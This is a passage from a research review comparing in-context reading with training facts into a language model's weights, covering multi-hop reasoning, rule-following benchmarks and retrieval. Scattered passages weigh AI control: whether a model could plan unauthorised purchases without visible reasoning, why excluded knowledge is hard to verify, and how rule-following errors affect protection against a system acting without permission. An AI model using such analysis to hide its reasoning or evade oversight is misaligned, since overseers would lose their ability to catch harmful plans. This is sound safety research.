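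Models did best when the facts were in both the weights and the context. In another condition, Detkov and colleagues put the facts in the prompt under their real names, among real decoys. With six links, accuracy in this condition was 36–71%, compared with 4–29% from context alone and 2–6% from the weights alone.

This last comparison is probably the most informative about training-time exclusion. A turbine model that reads about procurement for the first time has the facts only in its context, while an ordinary model given the same documents also has them in its weights. On long chains, the ordinary model would have a large advantage. The experiment may overstate that advantage because its invented names remove every useful association, while the turbine model would know ordinary English and some remarks about suppliers. Written reasoning might also narrow the gap.

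In another test, Detkov and colleagues listed the connections of a random network of 50 to 60 points, each with about three neighbours, and asked 15 open models to name points a given number of steps away. DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron could name a direct neighbour 99–100% of the time, but a point exactly two steps away only 9–40% of the time. The other twelve models, which ranged from 0.8 billion to 2.8 trillion weights, showed the same pattern. The network is harder than a Wikidata chain because it has several ways forward at each point instead of one, and the model also has to rule out points it could reach in one step. Without written reasoning, models can thus follow a short chain of facts through a document, but they are much worse at searching through branching connections.

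### Writing out the steps

Current models normally write out their reasoning before they answer, but this is not allowed in most of these tests. When Balesni and colleagues allowed it, the models could combine facts from separate training documents. Once a model has written "Russ is married to Hay", Hay's name is in its context, and it only has to recall one more fact.

In *Improving Latent Generalization Using Test-time Compute*, Chaudhry, Thiagarajan and Lampinen (2026) trained a model to do this deliberately. They fine-tuned Gemini 2.5 Flash on a hierarchy of categories like the one in nonsense words. They then taught it to write down what it remembered and reason from that, first with examples from another model and then with reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers.

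On syllogisms, the model did about as well as one with the entire dataset in its context. It could also apply the skill to a second hierarchy that it had learned but never practised reasoning about. Augmenting the training data didn't help with the second hierarchy, because the added data didn't include inferences about it.

Reversals remained difficult. If no other facts supported the reversed one, the model could only guess an answer and check whether the fact held in the order it had learned. This beat chance, but the checks were unreliable and accuracy stayed well below that of reading. Some other training methods do fix reversals. *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (2026) examined what two of them change inside a model and found that, even after the fix, the model behaves as if it stores the forward and reverse versions as separate entries rather than as a single fact it can use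 in both directions.

If a model has to write out its steps to combine what it knows, people or other AI systems can read them and could catch a harmful plan. This is partly why Balesni and colleagues studied two-fact questions. But the ImplicitHop results show that models can join three facts from their context without writing anything. A system that had just read the purchasing rules might therefore work out a short plan without writing it down, perhaps more easily than if it had learned the rules in training. Balesni and colleagues caution that questions about spouses and birthplaces are only a rough stand-in for the reasoning behind real misbehaviour.

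### One fact in many wordings

The cost comparison depends on the assumption that a model needs many restatements of a text to learn its contents reliably. In *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) measured how much the restatements help. They invented facts such as "Zorvathine is a metal that melts when cooled below −10 °C" and fine-tuned small models from Alibaba's Qwen3 family on them. They trained with either the same sentence repeated in two formats or 24 varied examples, including rewordings, questions with answers, consequences of the fact and contrasts with ordinary metals.

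They then asked questions that required using the fact, for example whether a Zorvathine vessel would stay solid while holding liquid nitrogen. A lenient grader accepted any answer that stated the fact, while a strict one accepted only the right conclusion, in this case that the vessel would melt. After training on repeated sentences, the models scored 26 to 28 percentage points higher with the lenient grader than with the strict one, so they could often state the fact but not use it. After training on varied examples, the gap was 3 to 4 points.

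More repetition did not help, even with eight times as many training steps, but variety did. In a separate test with the same number of steps, 24 different prompts cut the gap from 27.4 points to 5.4, although they only asked for the fact or reworded it and never applied it. If 24 restatements were also enough for the turbine firm's library, instead of the 100 assumed earlier, then after about 2,900 orders training would take less computation than reading.

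Part of the reason is that learning a fact differs from learning how to retrieve it. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It*, separated the two using a small model and imaginary countries. One copy of the model learned a set of capitals only from sentences like "The capital of A is B". Another learned the same capitals in five forms, including questions and short instructions. They then trained both copies on new capitals, written only as plain sentences.

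Both copies could complete those sentences almost perfectly. But when the prompt was a list entry, "– Capital of X:", which neither had seen before, the copy that had seen only sentences gave the right capital 0% of the time, and the other copy 97.7% of the time. The earlier practice helped even when it used wrong capitals, or currencies instead of capitals. Jang and colleagues cite a similar result by Allen-Zhu and Li, who found that mixing questions into pretraining made it possible to extract facts about people the questions had not covered.

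Fine-tuning experiments therefore probably understate how well a model can use knowledge from pretraining. Pretraining text covers an important rule of contract law in statutes, textbooks, exam questions and complaints on web forums, so the model sees it in many forms and from several directions. The fine-tuning data described each made-up celebrity in 30 wordings, but always in the same order. Still, the ImplicitHop chains used knowledge from pretraining, and models did far better there too when they could read the facts in context.

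These results also make it harder to check whether exclusion has worked. If a developer asks the turbine model about purchase orders and gets no sensible answer, the knowledge may be missing, or the model may be unable to retrieve it from that form of question. O'Neill and colleagues found something similar after fine-tuning a model on twenty facts in a row. When trained on repeated sentences, the model answered only 1% of questions about the first nineteen facts correctly. Yet for the facts on which it failed every question, the original sentence kept a median of 69% of the log-probability it had gained in training. About 69% of the wrong answers about these facts contained material from a fact the model had learned later. Some trace of the lost facts therefore remained, but O'Neill and colleagues did not show that anyone could recover them.

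When taught with varied examples, the model still correctly answered 46% of the questions about earlier facts. Teaching the later facts with varied examples raised accuracy on an earlier fact by about 38 points, while teaching the earlier fact itself that way made no clear difference.

Training the model on facts one at a time also lowered its average score on unrelated questions, from 81% to 62% after twenty facts with varied examples. Putting a fact in the prompt does not cause this loss.

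### Bringing old material back

A model can also look up something it has already trained on. Lampinen, Engelcke and colleagues argue in *Latent learning* (2025) that this helps because training mostly teaches a model to use information for the task at hand. The title comes from experiments in which rats explored a maze when neither hungry nor thirsty, and ignored the food and water in it. Later, when they were hungry, they ran straight to the food, which showed that they had learned where it was before they needed it.

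Models trained from scratch did not do this well. In one test, the model learned thousands of secret codes, each replacing 40 symbols with others. It saw the complete table for every code and practised encoding messages, but for some codes the practice messages never used certain symbols. Afterwards the model could recite the whole table, and it could encode those symbols if the table was in its context. Without the table in context, it almost always failed to encode them.

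When Lampinen and colleagues put the relevant training document back into the context, the model could encode the missing symbols. The same method also worked for reversed facts. In a maze, it helped agents find objects they had often passed but never had to visit, though they still did much worse than with targets they had navigated to before.

These tests left out the hardest part of retrieval, finding the right document, because the software always supplied at least one relevant document, usually with a few irrelevant ones. A real search program can miss the relevant passage, as Weller and colleagues showed. Retrieval also helped much less when the training documents included no examples of information that appeared and was then used in the same document. Accuracy was then only about 12% on reversed facts and 6% on the codes.

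That condition may do little to protect a domain-restricted system. Engineering textbooks often state a formula and then work through an example, so the turbine model could learn to use information in its context without training on anything about procurement.

### Where heavy training beat reading

The strongest result in favour of placing facts in the weights comes from Wang, Yue and colleagues' *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners* (2024). They trained small eight-layer models on artificial facts and continued long after the models had memorised them. In one experiment, a model had memorised all its training data after about 14,000 steps but could correctly combine at most 9% of the pairs of facts it had not seen together. After around 50 times as many steps, it got almost all of them right. Researchers call this delayed improvement grokking.

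Wang and colleagues explain it by the amount a model has to store. At first the model memorises every combination separately. Storing the basic facts and a rule for combining them takes less room, and training slightly favours solutions that need less storage, so the model eventually switches to the rule.

Even after 2 million training steps, the model still could not use the rule to combine facts that had appeared only on their own. It looked up the first fact in its lower layers and the second in its upper layers, and the upper layers stored only facts that had been used as the second fact in training. Comparisons, such as which of two people is older, did not have this problem, because the model could look up both ages at once in the same layers.

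Wang and colleagues then made the comparisons much harder. Suppose the question is whether Ann is younger than Bob, and no fact gives either age. The model may have been given the facts that Ann is younger than Carl, who is 30, and that Dora, who is 40, is younger than Bob. These facts imply that Ann is younger than Bob, but the model has to find Carl and Dora first. Each person in a question appeared in more than 50 facts, each linking person like Carl or Dora appeared in more than 900, and nothing in the wording pointed to the right ones.

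The heavily trained model got 99.3% of these questions right. It had worked out most of the missing values during training, so it no longer needed to search for the linking people. Gemini 1.5 Pro, with all the facts in its context (about 28,200 per question), got 28.7% right, below the 33.3% expected from guessing. The best score with facts in the context was 37.3%, when a program first cut them down to the roughly 5,400 nearest to the two people. GPT-4-Turbo did no better than chance.

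Written reasoning lowered Gemini's accuracy to 11 or 12%, mostly because the model concluded that the facts were not enough to answer the question.

Both of these large models came out before models trained to reason at length became common, so their scores are a poor guide to what current models could do. The puzzle also follows exact rules, so a model that can run code could solve it with a short program. But the ImplicitHop networks suggest that searching a text without written reasoning is still hard for much newer models.

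The amount of material also matters. Reading facts in the context worked better than training on them when the context covered a few dozen celebrities, seventeen chains or 275 short articles, and included everything the model needed. The turbine firm's library is much larger, and its important rules may be several documents apart. Ordering forty castings probably takes a short chain of facts from a few of those documents, and reading works best for that kind of task. Finding out which of several thousand suppliers would ship without a valid signature would be much more like the search for Carl and Dora.

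## Learning an unfamiliar body of rules from documents

Ordering forty castings may require only a short chain of facts, but the order must also follow many rules at once. The turbine model needs the right form, signature and late-delivery clause, and it must leave out anything the firm forbids. The experiments with invented spouses and nonsense animals did not test whether a model can follow many rules at once, because each question had a single short answer.

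### An exam on invented rules

CL-bench comes closer. Dou, Zhang and colleagues at Tencent and Fudan University published it in February 2026. Each task gives a model documents that it almost certainly did not see in training, and a job that depends on them. (Snorkel AI's *Continual Learning Bench* is a different test.)

One of the documents is the criminal code of the Sol Accord, an invented treaty between governments and corporations that operate in space. The model has to decide whether a party called KOR-77 and an AI that handles docking can each be criminally liable, for which offences, with what degree of intent or negligence, and who may prosecute. It must give a one-sentence verdict, then reasons that cite the code by part and section, without appealing to real law. Other tasks use a manual for delivery drones, a made-up programming language or measurements of an electron moving through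 a magnetic field.

Experts in each field wrote the tasks. They invented material, altered real documents, or chose texts too recent or obscure for a model to have learned much about them. Each set of documents and its tasks took about 20 hours to prepare. The benchmark has 500 sets of documents, 1,899 tasks and 31,607 yes-or-no marking criteria, or about 17 per task. The input averages 10,400 tokens, roughly 8,000 words, and the longest is 65,000 tokens. It contains everything the model needs, so a failed search cannot explain a wrong answer.

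GPT-5.1 marks the answers. A task counts as solved only if the answer meets every criterion.

### How models scored in early 2026

The ten leading models that Dou and colleagues tested solved 17.2% of the tasks on average. GPT-5.1 did best with 23.7%, ahead of Claude Opus 4.5 with 21.1%. When the researchers removed the documents from a sample of 1,000 tasks, GPT-5.1 solved 0.9% of them, so nearly all its successes depended on the documents. Its 23.7% is also evidence of real learning, because few people could read an unfamiliar legal code and apply it correctly within a minute or two, though Dou and colleagues did not test any people.

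Models did worst when they had to work out the rules from data or by acting in a simulated environment. They solved 11.8% of these tasks on average, about 6 percentage points less than in the other categories. The turbine model can read a firm's purchasing rules in its manual, but nobody may have written down that one foundry always ships late in August. The model would have to infer that from delivery records.

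The legal tasks show a similar difference. Every model solved more than 29% of the tasks that mostly involved finding and applying explicit provisions, and GPT-5.1 solved over 40%. One such task is to find the exact sentence in a 2025 appeal judgment that states when a time limit begins to run. Models did much worse at giving legal advice, which requires them to identify the parties, weigh the evidence and reach a conclusion, as in the Sol Accord case. One model scored more than 25 points lower on these tasks. The turbine model would probably find the contract's clause on "minor deviations" more reliably than it could decide whether the firm must accept a particular batch.

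Scores also fell as the documents got longer. Most models solved 25–35% of tasks with less than 4,000 tokens of context, but only 5–10% with more than 32,000. GPT-5.1 did best at that length, solving 16.2%. Tasks with longer documents may also be harder in other ways, so length may not be the only cause.

### One credit too many

In one task, a law student asks for two timetables for the coming semester, one with as few credits as possible and one with as many as possible. The student took 15 credits last semester and has to take Torts. The course book limits students to 13–18 credits per semester and 29–32 per year. The answers are therefore

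fewest credits = the larger of 13 and 29 − 15, which is 14

most credits = the smaller of 18 and 32 − 15, which is 17

GPT-5.2 offered one timetable with 14 credits and one with 18. It matched the courses to the right sections and exam times. The 14 credits were correct, but the student had already given that figure in the request. For the higher figure, GPT-5.2 applied the semester limit but missed the yearly limit in the same sentence of the course book, so the task counted as failed.

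This mistake could have led the student to register for all 18 credits and learn only later that they needed special permission. According to the course book, the registration system blocks anything above 18 credits in a semester, but it lists no such block for the yearly total. An experienced adviser would probably check both limits out of habit.

Gemini 3 Pro made a more worrying mistake. A user wanted to fly hazardous goods by drone in gusting wind, and told the model to bypass the safety checks with a command that did not exist. The model rightly refused and wrote a safer procedure, but it left out the drone's number and the destination. It also left out the mandatory request for airspace clearance, even though its explanation mentioned a related error code.

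### Content and local rules

*Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification* (Zhong, Li and colleagues, July 2026) examined these failures in more detail. It reran GPT-5.1 with a medium amount of reasoning, and the model solved 22.6% of the tasks but met 76.0% of the individual criteria.

The paper separates two things a model has to learn from a document. Content is what the answer should state. Local rules, which the paper calls specifications, govern how the model must give the answer or carry out the action in that setting. Suppose a model is checking an event log and a reserved event number is missing. Identifying the missing number is content. If the documentation requires the exact warning "Sequence_Gap_Warning", that requirement is a local rule. A model that writes "missing number" instead has found the problem but broken the rule.

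Zhong and colleagues classified 55.4% of all criteria as local rules, 22.6% as content, and the rest as ambiguous. In the 281 tasks where GPT-5.1 missed exactly one criterion, that criterion was a local rule 75.3% of the time. Someone who read only the user's question could have inferred just 23.3% of such rules, but 95.5% were traceable to the task or its documents. The criteria were therefore mostly fair, in the sense that a careful reader could have known about them.

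Zhong and colleagues' results support a weaker claim than their conclusion that learning local rules is a key bottleneck. Local rules make up 71% of the criteria that the researchers could classify, so one would expect them to account for most near misses even if they were no harder to meet than the content criteria. GPT-5.1 seems to have been about equally unreliable at both, meeting 76.7% of the local rules and 73.4% of the content criteria.

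Near misses were also less common than readers might infer from the 76%. The 281 tasks in which GPT-5.1 missed only one criterion are about a fifth of those it failed. In the rest, it missed at least two.

### Listing the rules before answering

Zhong and colleagues tried twelve existing methods that might have helped. Some searched the documents for relevant passages or reorganised them into summaries or graphs. Others had the model criticise its draft or write its own checklist. The twelve methods scored between 19.0% and 23.3%, so none was much better than just giving GPT-5.1 the documents.

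Search probably did little because many local rules do not resemble the request. A search about forty castings may miss the purchasing manual's rule that any order from a new supplier needs a second quotation, because the rule does not mention castings.

The method that worked best has four steps:

1. The model reads the request and the documents and lists the local rules that a valid answer must follow.
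2. It writes a draft with this list in its context.
3. It checks the draft against each item on the list.
4. It repairs whatever the check found wrong.

The first two steps raised GPT-5.1's score from 22.6% to 26.1%, and all four raised it to 28.1%. The full method also raised Gemini 3 Pro's score by 6 points and a small Qwen model's by 5. When GPT-5.1 drafted an answer before making the list, it scored only 23.7%, even with checking and repair. It did worse with a list from a different task than with no list.

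More computation alone did not produce this gain. The four steps used about 92,000 generated tokens and took 132 seconds per task, compared with 19,000 tokens and 45 seconds for a direct answer. When Zhong and colleagues instead took a majority vote over repeated answers, using about as many tokens as the four steps, the model scored 24.1%.

Some of the improvement may come from learning what the examiners wanted. GPT-5.1 saw ten sample lists for other tasks before it made its own. Without these samples, the four steps gave 26.7%, so about a quarter of the gain depended on them. A purchasing department could also supply a few examples of correct orders, but a system trying to buy something without permission might not have them.

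The lists covered 94% of the unambiguous criteria at least in part and contradicted fewer than 1%. But when GPT-5.1 still failed a criterion after all four steps, the relevant requirement was on its own list 83% of the time. In most of these failures, then, the model had already found and stated the rule, and didn't follow it even though it was in the context both in the documents and in the model's own words.

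### Shallow learning or strict marking?

Under all-or-nothing marking, a modest error rate produces a very low score. If a model had a 76% chance of meeting each criterion, independently of the others, it would solve only about 1% (0.76¹⁷) of tasks with 17 criteria. To solve half of them, it would need a 96% chance of meeting each criterion. GPT-5.1 solved far more than 1% of tasks, partly because some have few criteria and probably also because its mistakes are concentrated in certain tasks.

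Some criteria are also questionable. In one task, GPT-5.1 found a workable four-turn plan for a board game but failed partly because it wrote more than seven sentences. In another, a user supplied an extract from Ontario's elevator regulations and asked who "the Corporation" was. GPT-5.1 named the Technical Standards and Safety Authority and noted that the extract did not define the term. One criterion required that name, while another required a statement that the extract did not identify the corporation. The answer failed partly because the model had used what it already knew.

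Marking errors could lower the scores further. If GPT-5.1, the marker, wrongly failed just 2% of the criteria that an answer met, a perfect answer to a 17-criterion task would fail 29% of the time. Dou and colleagues had people check its marking of 100 answers and found it more than 90% accurate, which does not rule out a 2% error rate. But Zhong and colleagues found some evidence that the near misses were genuine. When they deleted the one failed criterion from each of the 281 tasks and reran the answering and marking three times, 99% of the tasks passed.

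Strict grading explains only part of the low score. If a task with one missed criterion still counted as solved, GPT-5.1 would have solved about 37% of tasks. Few of the local rules concern style. The table lists the main kinds of rule, each with an invented example from a purchasing department. The last two columns show how often GPT-5.1 followed each kind when it answered directly and when it used the four steps.

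| Kind of local rule | Purchasing example | Share of local rules | Direct answer | Four steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checks and special cases | Confirm a new supplier's bank details by phone | 42.9% | 81.0% | 85.0% |
| Prohibitions | Never split an order to stay under a spending limit | 14.7% | 80.1% | 85.3% |
| Order of steps | Get approval before contacting the foundry | 12.6% | 68.4% | 74.6% |
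| Required structure | Fill in every field of the order form | 9.5% | 78.4% | 82.9% |
| Use of sources | Cite the clause that allows a late-delivery charge | 6.2% | 79.1% | 84.1% |
| Completeness | List the inspection result for all forty castings | 4.6% | 65.9% | 75.7% |
| Exact wording | Head the order "Subject to inspection" | 3.0% | 66.4% | 73.3% |
| Role, tone and style | Write formally | 1.2% | 59.1% | 72.0% |

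A firm could tolerate an order in the wrong tone, but not a purchasing agent that ignores one prohibition in five. Strict marking is therefore closer than the 76% figure to the right standard for ordinary work in an institution. It is too strict in one respect, because real institutions often let people correct their mistakes. If the turbine model sends an order without a part number, a clerk at the foundry will probably ask for it, and the model can then correct the order. CL-bench does not measure how well a model recovers after such a reply.

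The same unreliability gives less protection against a system that acts without permission. Some mistakes would stop the system, such as submitting an order without a valid signature, which the foundry would reject. Others would remove a safeguard and let the order through, much as Gemini 3 Pro left airspace clearance out of a flight procedure. The system would also need to follow only the rules in the manual that somebody checks.

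### Newer models

These scores are out of date, because the developers of GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro have since released GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4. Public results on CL-bench have not kept up with these releases. LLM Stats' *CL-bench*, a page that collects benchmark results, lists only one model, MiniMax M3, with 20.5%. *Ask Before You Answer* (October 2026) still gives GPT-5.1's 28.1% as the best reported result.

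Other tests suggest that models have improved more at handling long documents than at following exact instructions. In November, 快科技's *千问、腾讯混元与Kimi并列第一，中文大模型最新榜单公布* (2026) reported results from SuperCLUE, a Chinese benchmark. Tencent's Hy4 scored 88.86 on very long contexts, 41 points above its preview version, and 50.00 on following exact instructions, a gain of 19 points. Both were the best scores of any Chinese model. The two scales may not be comparable, but a score of 50 on following exact instructions would still be a problem in a purchasing department.

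A gap between partial and complete success also remains in programming. *Multi-step SWE* (2026) tested nine frontier models on software tasks in which each step builds on the model's earlier code. The best, Claude Opus 5.5, passed 56.8% of the steps but solved only 18.5% of the tasks in a single attempt and 31.9% within four. If every attempt at every task had an independent 18.5% chance of success, the model would have solved about 56% within four attempts. Repeated attempts therefore helped, but the model kept failing many of the same tasks. Because the test covers long programming projects, it is weak evidence of how a current model would score on the Sol Accord code. A current model could well do much better on CL-bench than GPT-5.1 did.

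### Messy and visual documents

Much of what people know about an institution is in emails, chats and scattered notes. *CL-bench Life* (2026) uses this kind of material, including conversations among several people, personal archives and records of someone's activities. It has 405 tasks and 5,348 criteria, according to Epoch AI. An equivalent task for the turbine model would be to work out from a year of messages that the finance director has stopped approving orders on Fridays.

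*CLBench-V* (Wei, Li and colleagues, 2026) added pictures, charts, maps and scanned pages. Its 3,443 tasks fall into three levels: finding evidence, applying new information with familiar methods, and learning something new. One middle-level task asks for a company's return on equity. The formula is standard (profit margin times asset turnover times equity multiplier), but the model has to find the numbers in a long financial report. The best of six models scored 0.28 out of 1 overall. The model that was best at finding evidence was not the best at applying new information.

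### The missing comparison

Neither Dou and colleagues nor Zhong and colleagues trained a matched group of models on the Sol Accord code or the drone manual and gave them the same tasks, so their results do not compare reading a document with training on it. The benchmark's licence permits its use only for evaluation, which may discourage others from making that comparison.

Training might not prevent many of these failures. GPT-5.2 gave the wrong credit limit because it did not combine two numbers, and in the experiments on invented facts, models were often worse at combining facts they were fine-tuned on. But a model trained on thousands of real timetables might have learned to check the yearly total every time. Until someone compares learning these rules in training with learning them by reading, the 76% of tasks that GPT-5.1 failed cannot be attributed to learning by reading.

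The scores may also be higher than a domain-restricted system would get. Before it read the Sol Accord code, GPT-5.1 had already learned in training what negligence, jurisdiction and prosecution were, but a turbine model trained without legal texts would not have.

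## Retrieval against further training on real-world knowledge

Researchers have often compared reading with training on simpler material than a legal code, using real facts that a model has not learned. In these comparisons the system usually has to find the right document first, unlike in CL-bench, where it was always in the context. Retrieval often fails at this step.

### From a question to a passage

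Retrieval takes five steps, and each can lose something the model needs.

1. The software splits the documents into passages, often of a few hundred words. Suppose a foundry's terms define "delivery" in clause 2 and state in clause 14 that risk passes on delivery. If the clauses end up in separate passages, neither passage shows who pays for castings damaged on the road.
2. It builds an index. A keyword index lists the passages that contain each word, while an embedding index stores a vector for each passage. A single vector loses detail, and Liu, Cao and Li (2026), in *RAG or Learning?*, note that it often represents dates poorly.
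3. It searches the index for passages that match the question. BM25, a standard keyword method, scores a passage by the query words it contains and gives rare words more weight. It can miss a clause about a "consignment" if the user asks about a "shipment". Embedding search copes better with synonyms but may return the terms of a different foundry.
4. It ranks the matches and passes on only the best few, often three or five. Questions that need two passages suffer most here. If each passage has an independent 80% chance of making the cut, both make it only 64% of the time.
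5. The model reads the passages and answers. It may overlook the relevant sentence, or answer from memory instead.

To find out whether the search or the reading failed, researchers check how often the retrieved text contains the answer. They also give the model the right passage and see how well it answers.

### Two early results

In *When Not to Trust Language Models* (2022), Mallen, Asai and colleagues introduced PopQA, a set of about 14,000 questions on facts from Wikidata. Each question is labelled with the number of views its subject's Wikipedia page gets. Models did fairly well on popular subjects and badly on obscure ones, and larger models improved mainly on the popular ones. Retrieval helped most with obscure subjects, where small models with retrieval beat much larger models without it. It sometimes made answers about popular subjects worse, because a misleading passage led the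 model to get a question wrong that it could already answer correctly.

In *Fine-Tuning or Retrieval?* (2023), Ovadia, Brief and colleagues compared retrieval with further training by testing three models of about 7 billion weights on exam subjects and on news from after the models' training. Retrieval consistently did better. Further training helped more when the text included several paraphrases of each fact, which fits the later experiments on invented facts.

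### Facts that change

A single passage was usually enough to answer those early questions, but Liu, Cao and Li asked harder ones. They used Wikipedia to track people and organisations in ten fields, such as company leadership and sports transfers, from January 2024 to October 2025, and recorded the date of each change. The world's richest person, for example, changed six times.

Some questions could be answered from one record, such as who held the title on August 20, 2025. Others needed several records about one subject, such as who held it at any point in 2024, or records about different subjects, such as which company's rising share price made Elon Musk lose the title on September 10, 2025. The researchers also asked about the years before 2024, which the models could know about from pretraining.

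The table gives the scores of Llama 3.1 8B, whose training ended before 2024. Fine-tuning here means training an adapter, a small set of extra weights, while the original weights stay fixed. In repeated search, the model looks at the results and decides whether to search again.

| Method | Years before 2024 | One new fact | One subject, several dates | Several subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 46% | 11% | 1% | 2% |
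| Fine-tuning | 35% | 71% | 4% | 10% |
| One search | 11% | 80% | 40% | 17% |
| Repeated search | 6% | 65% | 47% | 32% |
| Chronos | 50% | 92% | 64% | 61% |

Fine-tuning taught the model most of the single facts, but the model could rarely combine them. Editing methods, which alter selected weights to overwrite individual facts, mostly did worse. After edits with one such method, ROME, the model correctly answered only 3% of questions about single new facts, and its score on questions about the years before 2024 fell from 46% to 11%.

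Retrieval was better than further training for new facts and much worse for old ones. GPT-4o showed the same pattern. A single search raised its score on single new facts from 15% to 87%, but it scored only 25% on questions about several subjects. On questions about the years before 2024, its score fell from 61% to 10%. The collection it searched contained nothing from before 2024, so a search for the richest person in March 2014 could only return later holders of the title. GPT-4o had known many of the old answers but apparently stopped using them once it was given irrelevant records.

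The results for Chronos, a method that Liu, Cao and Li designed for such questions, support this explanation. Chronos ranks each record by

score = α × similarity + (1 − α) × e^(−Δ/τ)

where Δ is how far the record's date lies outside the period in the question, τ sets how slowly the score drops with that distance, and α sets how much the topic counts relative to the date. It puts the best records on a timeline and then asks the model to add what it remembers from earlier years. With this step, GPT-4o got 64% of the questions about the years before 2024 right. Without it, the score was 6%.

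Chronos also raised GPT-4o's score on questions about several subjects to 71%, but this evidence is weaker. The percentages imply that there were only 59 such questions. The system searched tidy, dated records instead of ordinary documents, and the same people designed the method and the test.

Much of what a purchasing department needs to know changes over time. If a model is trained in March on who may approve large orders, it will probably still give the same name in June, after that person has left. A model that looks up the current list will give the right name, as long as the search doesn't also return the old list.

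### How often search finds the page

*In-Cell Learning* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compared training and retrieval on the same sentences. It took 2,000 of the most obscure facts in PopQA and stated each in three sentences. One copy of a small Qwen3 model trained on these sentences, while another could search for them among 200,000 Wikipedia paragraphs. In a harder version, each sentence was placed in the middle of one of those paragraphs.

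The results below are for the model with 4 billion weights. When the token counts differ between versions, the table gives the count for separate sentences first.

| Source of the facts | Separate sentences | Buried sentences | Tokens per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16% | 16% | 75 |
| Keyword search, best five passages | 98% | 75% | 397 / 827 |
| Embedding search, best five passages | 99% | 42% | 236 / 686 |
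| Right passages supplied | 99% | 98% | 226 / 754 |
| Weights | 90% | 90% | 75 |
| Weights and keyword search | 99% | 92% | 397 / 827 |

The model answered 98% of the questions when given the right text, even when the relevant sentence was in the middle of a long paragraph. Finding the text was harder. Keyword search put the answer in the top five results only 80% of the time, and embedding search only 49%. Training avoided this problem because the model didn't have to search.

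The buried version probably makes search look worse than it is, because it may put a sentence about an obscure painter in a paragraph about a naval battle. In a real document, the surrounding text is usually about the same subject, which helps the search program find the sentence.

Questions with two links were harder for retrieval even when the sentences stood alone. On a separate set of facts, including drugs, their uses and their ingredients, keyword search led to the right answer on 86% of these questions. This fell to 68% when the 200,000 paragraphs were added as distractors. A model that had the facts in its weights and also retrieved one sentence got 96%, because the sentence gave it the first link and it remembered the second.

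The wording of the training text may partly explain that 96%. In one version, most of the medical sentences named a drug's use and its ingredient together, so the model may not always have needed two steps. Because the text at first never went from a disease to its drug, models could name the drug for only 4–8% of the diseases. Liu, Lu and colleagues fixed this by adding one sentence per drug.

Storing knowledge in the weights also saved tokens. The 75 tokens in the table include the question and four worked examples, so retrieval added 15 to 752 tokens, depending on the method. But the trained model was slower. It took about 0.7 seconds per question, against 0.3 to 0.4 for keyword search with five passages, because the research software recalculated the trained changes every time it ran the model. Training can also damage other abilities. When Liu, Lu and colleagues wrote facts into the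 4B model, its score on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible continuations for text, fell by 6 points, although its score on a hard science exam rose by 3.

Search failed more often on real medical evidence. *MedKIT* (Thede, Atri and colleagues, 2026) used a database of cancer trials that compares pairs of treatments. An entry might say, for example, that one drug combination is inferior to another for colon cancer after surgery. The study tested 12 methods on five models with 4 or 8 billion weights, using 283 results from 2025 onwards that arrived in weekly batches.

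When the correct evidence was in the context, the models' scores rose by 20 to 50 percentage points on every type of task. When BM25 searched for the evidence, they rose by only 11 points on the basic comparison and hardly at all on the other tasks. BM25 had the right evidence in its top three results only about 40% of the time, and the models sometimes failed to use it when it was there. Letting the model plan its own searches did not help much, although in the tests of changing facts it had roughly doubled scores on questions about several subjects. Models with 4 and 8 billion weights may be too weak to search well, and current systems are far larger.

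### What training on the medical results taught

Thede and colleagues asked about each trial result in five ways. They first asked the question that the method had used to teach the result, "Is treatment A superior, inferior or no different to B?" They then reworded it, swapped A and B, asked for an open-ended comparison, and finally asked which treatment the model would recommend, without mentioning the comparison.

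Repeated fine-tuning added 49 points on the original question, 36 on the reworded one and 19 on the one with A and B swapped. It added almost nothing on open comparisons or recommendations. MEMOIR, the best editing method, gained 60 points on the original question and 51 on the reworded one, but only 14 on the swapped one. Its scores on open comparisons and recommendations fell slightly. GRACE, which keeps its edits in a separate lookup table, gained 46 points on the original question but half a point on the reworded one.

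A hospital would care most about the recommendations. A model that can repeat a trial result but still recommends the inferior treatment has not learned anything useful. The models were capable of these tasks, since they did better with the evidence in context. Their problem was applying facts they had learned in training. Similarly, a turbine model trained on the sentence "new suppliers need a second quotation" could recite the rule and then order from a new supplier without getting one.

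Models also lost some of what they had learned from earlier batches as they were trained on later ones. After repeated fine-tuning, the gains on older results were 20 to 30 points lower than on the newest, and scores on general abilities fell by about 3.5% to 5.6%. Retrieval caused no such losses because it didn't change the weights. Four of the methods also improved direct recall of Wikidata facts by 38 to 75 points without improving on questions that combined facts, so this weakness isn't limited to medicine or to comparisons.

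### How much training a fact needs

Training gave the right answer for 90% of obscure facts in *In-Cell Learning*, but Tang, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Parametric Knowledge Injection in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, got far worse results from it. They collected 300 news articles from 2025, which three models of 1 to 7 billion weights could not have seen in training, and generated 600 questions about them. Depending on the model, the scores were:

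- 7–16% with no help
- 64–70% with the right passages in the context
- 9–20% with adapters trained on those passages
- 70–77% with both

The amount of training probably explains most of the difference from *In-Cell Learning*. Tang and colleagues trained each adapter for a single pass over one rewritten version of the passage and three questions with answers. Liu, Lu and colleagues trained for much longer. In their test with 10,000 invented facts, each worded four ways, a model recalled 31% of the facts after 6 passes and 92% after 24. Twenty-four passes give 96 exposures per fact, close to the 100 restatements assumed in the cost comparison for the turbine firm's library. Trained knowledge can therefore be nearly as accurate as retrieved knowledge on single questions, but only if the developer pays for many passes.

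The choice of score can also change the result. Earlier papers found that document adapters beat ordinary retrieval, but they used F1, which combines the share of the model's words that match the reference answer with the share of the reference answer's words that the model gave. Tang and colleagues give an example of two correct answers about a singer's accident. "Her nose" scored 1.0, while "her nose, as she fractured it and lost some teeth" scored 0.33. The adapters had learned to answer briefly, and most of their advantage disappeared when Tang and colleagues counted any answer that contained the right fact as correct.

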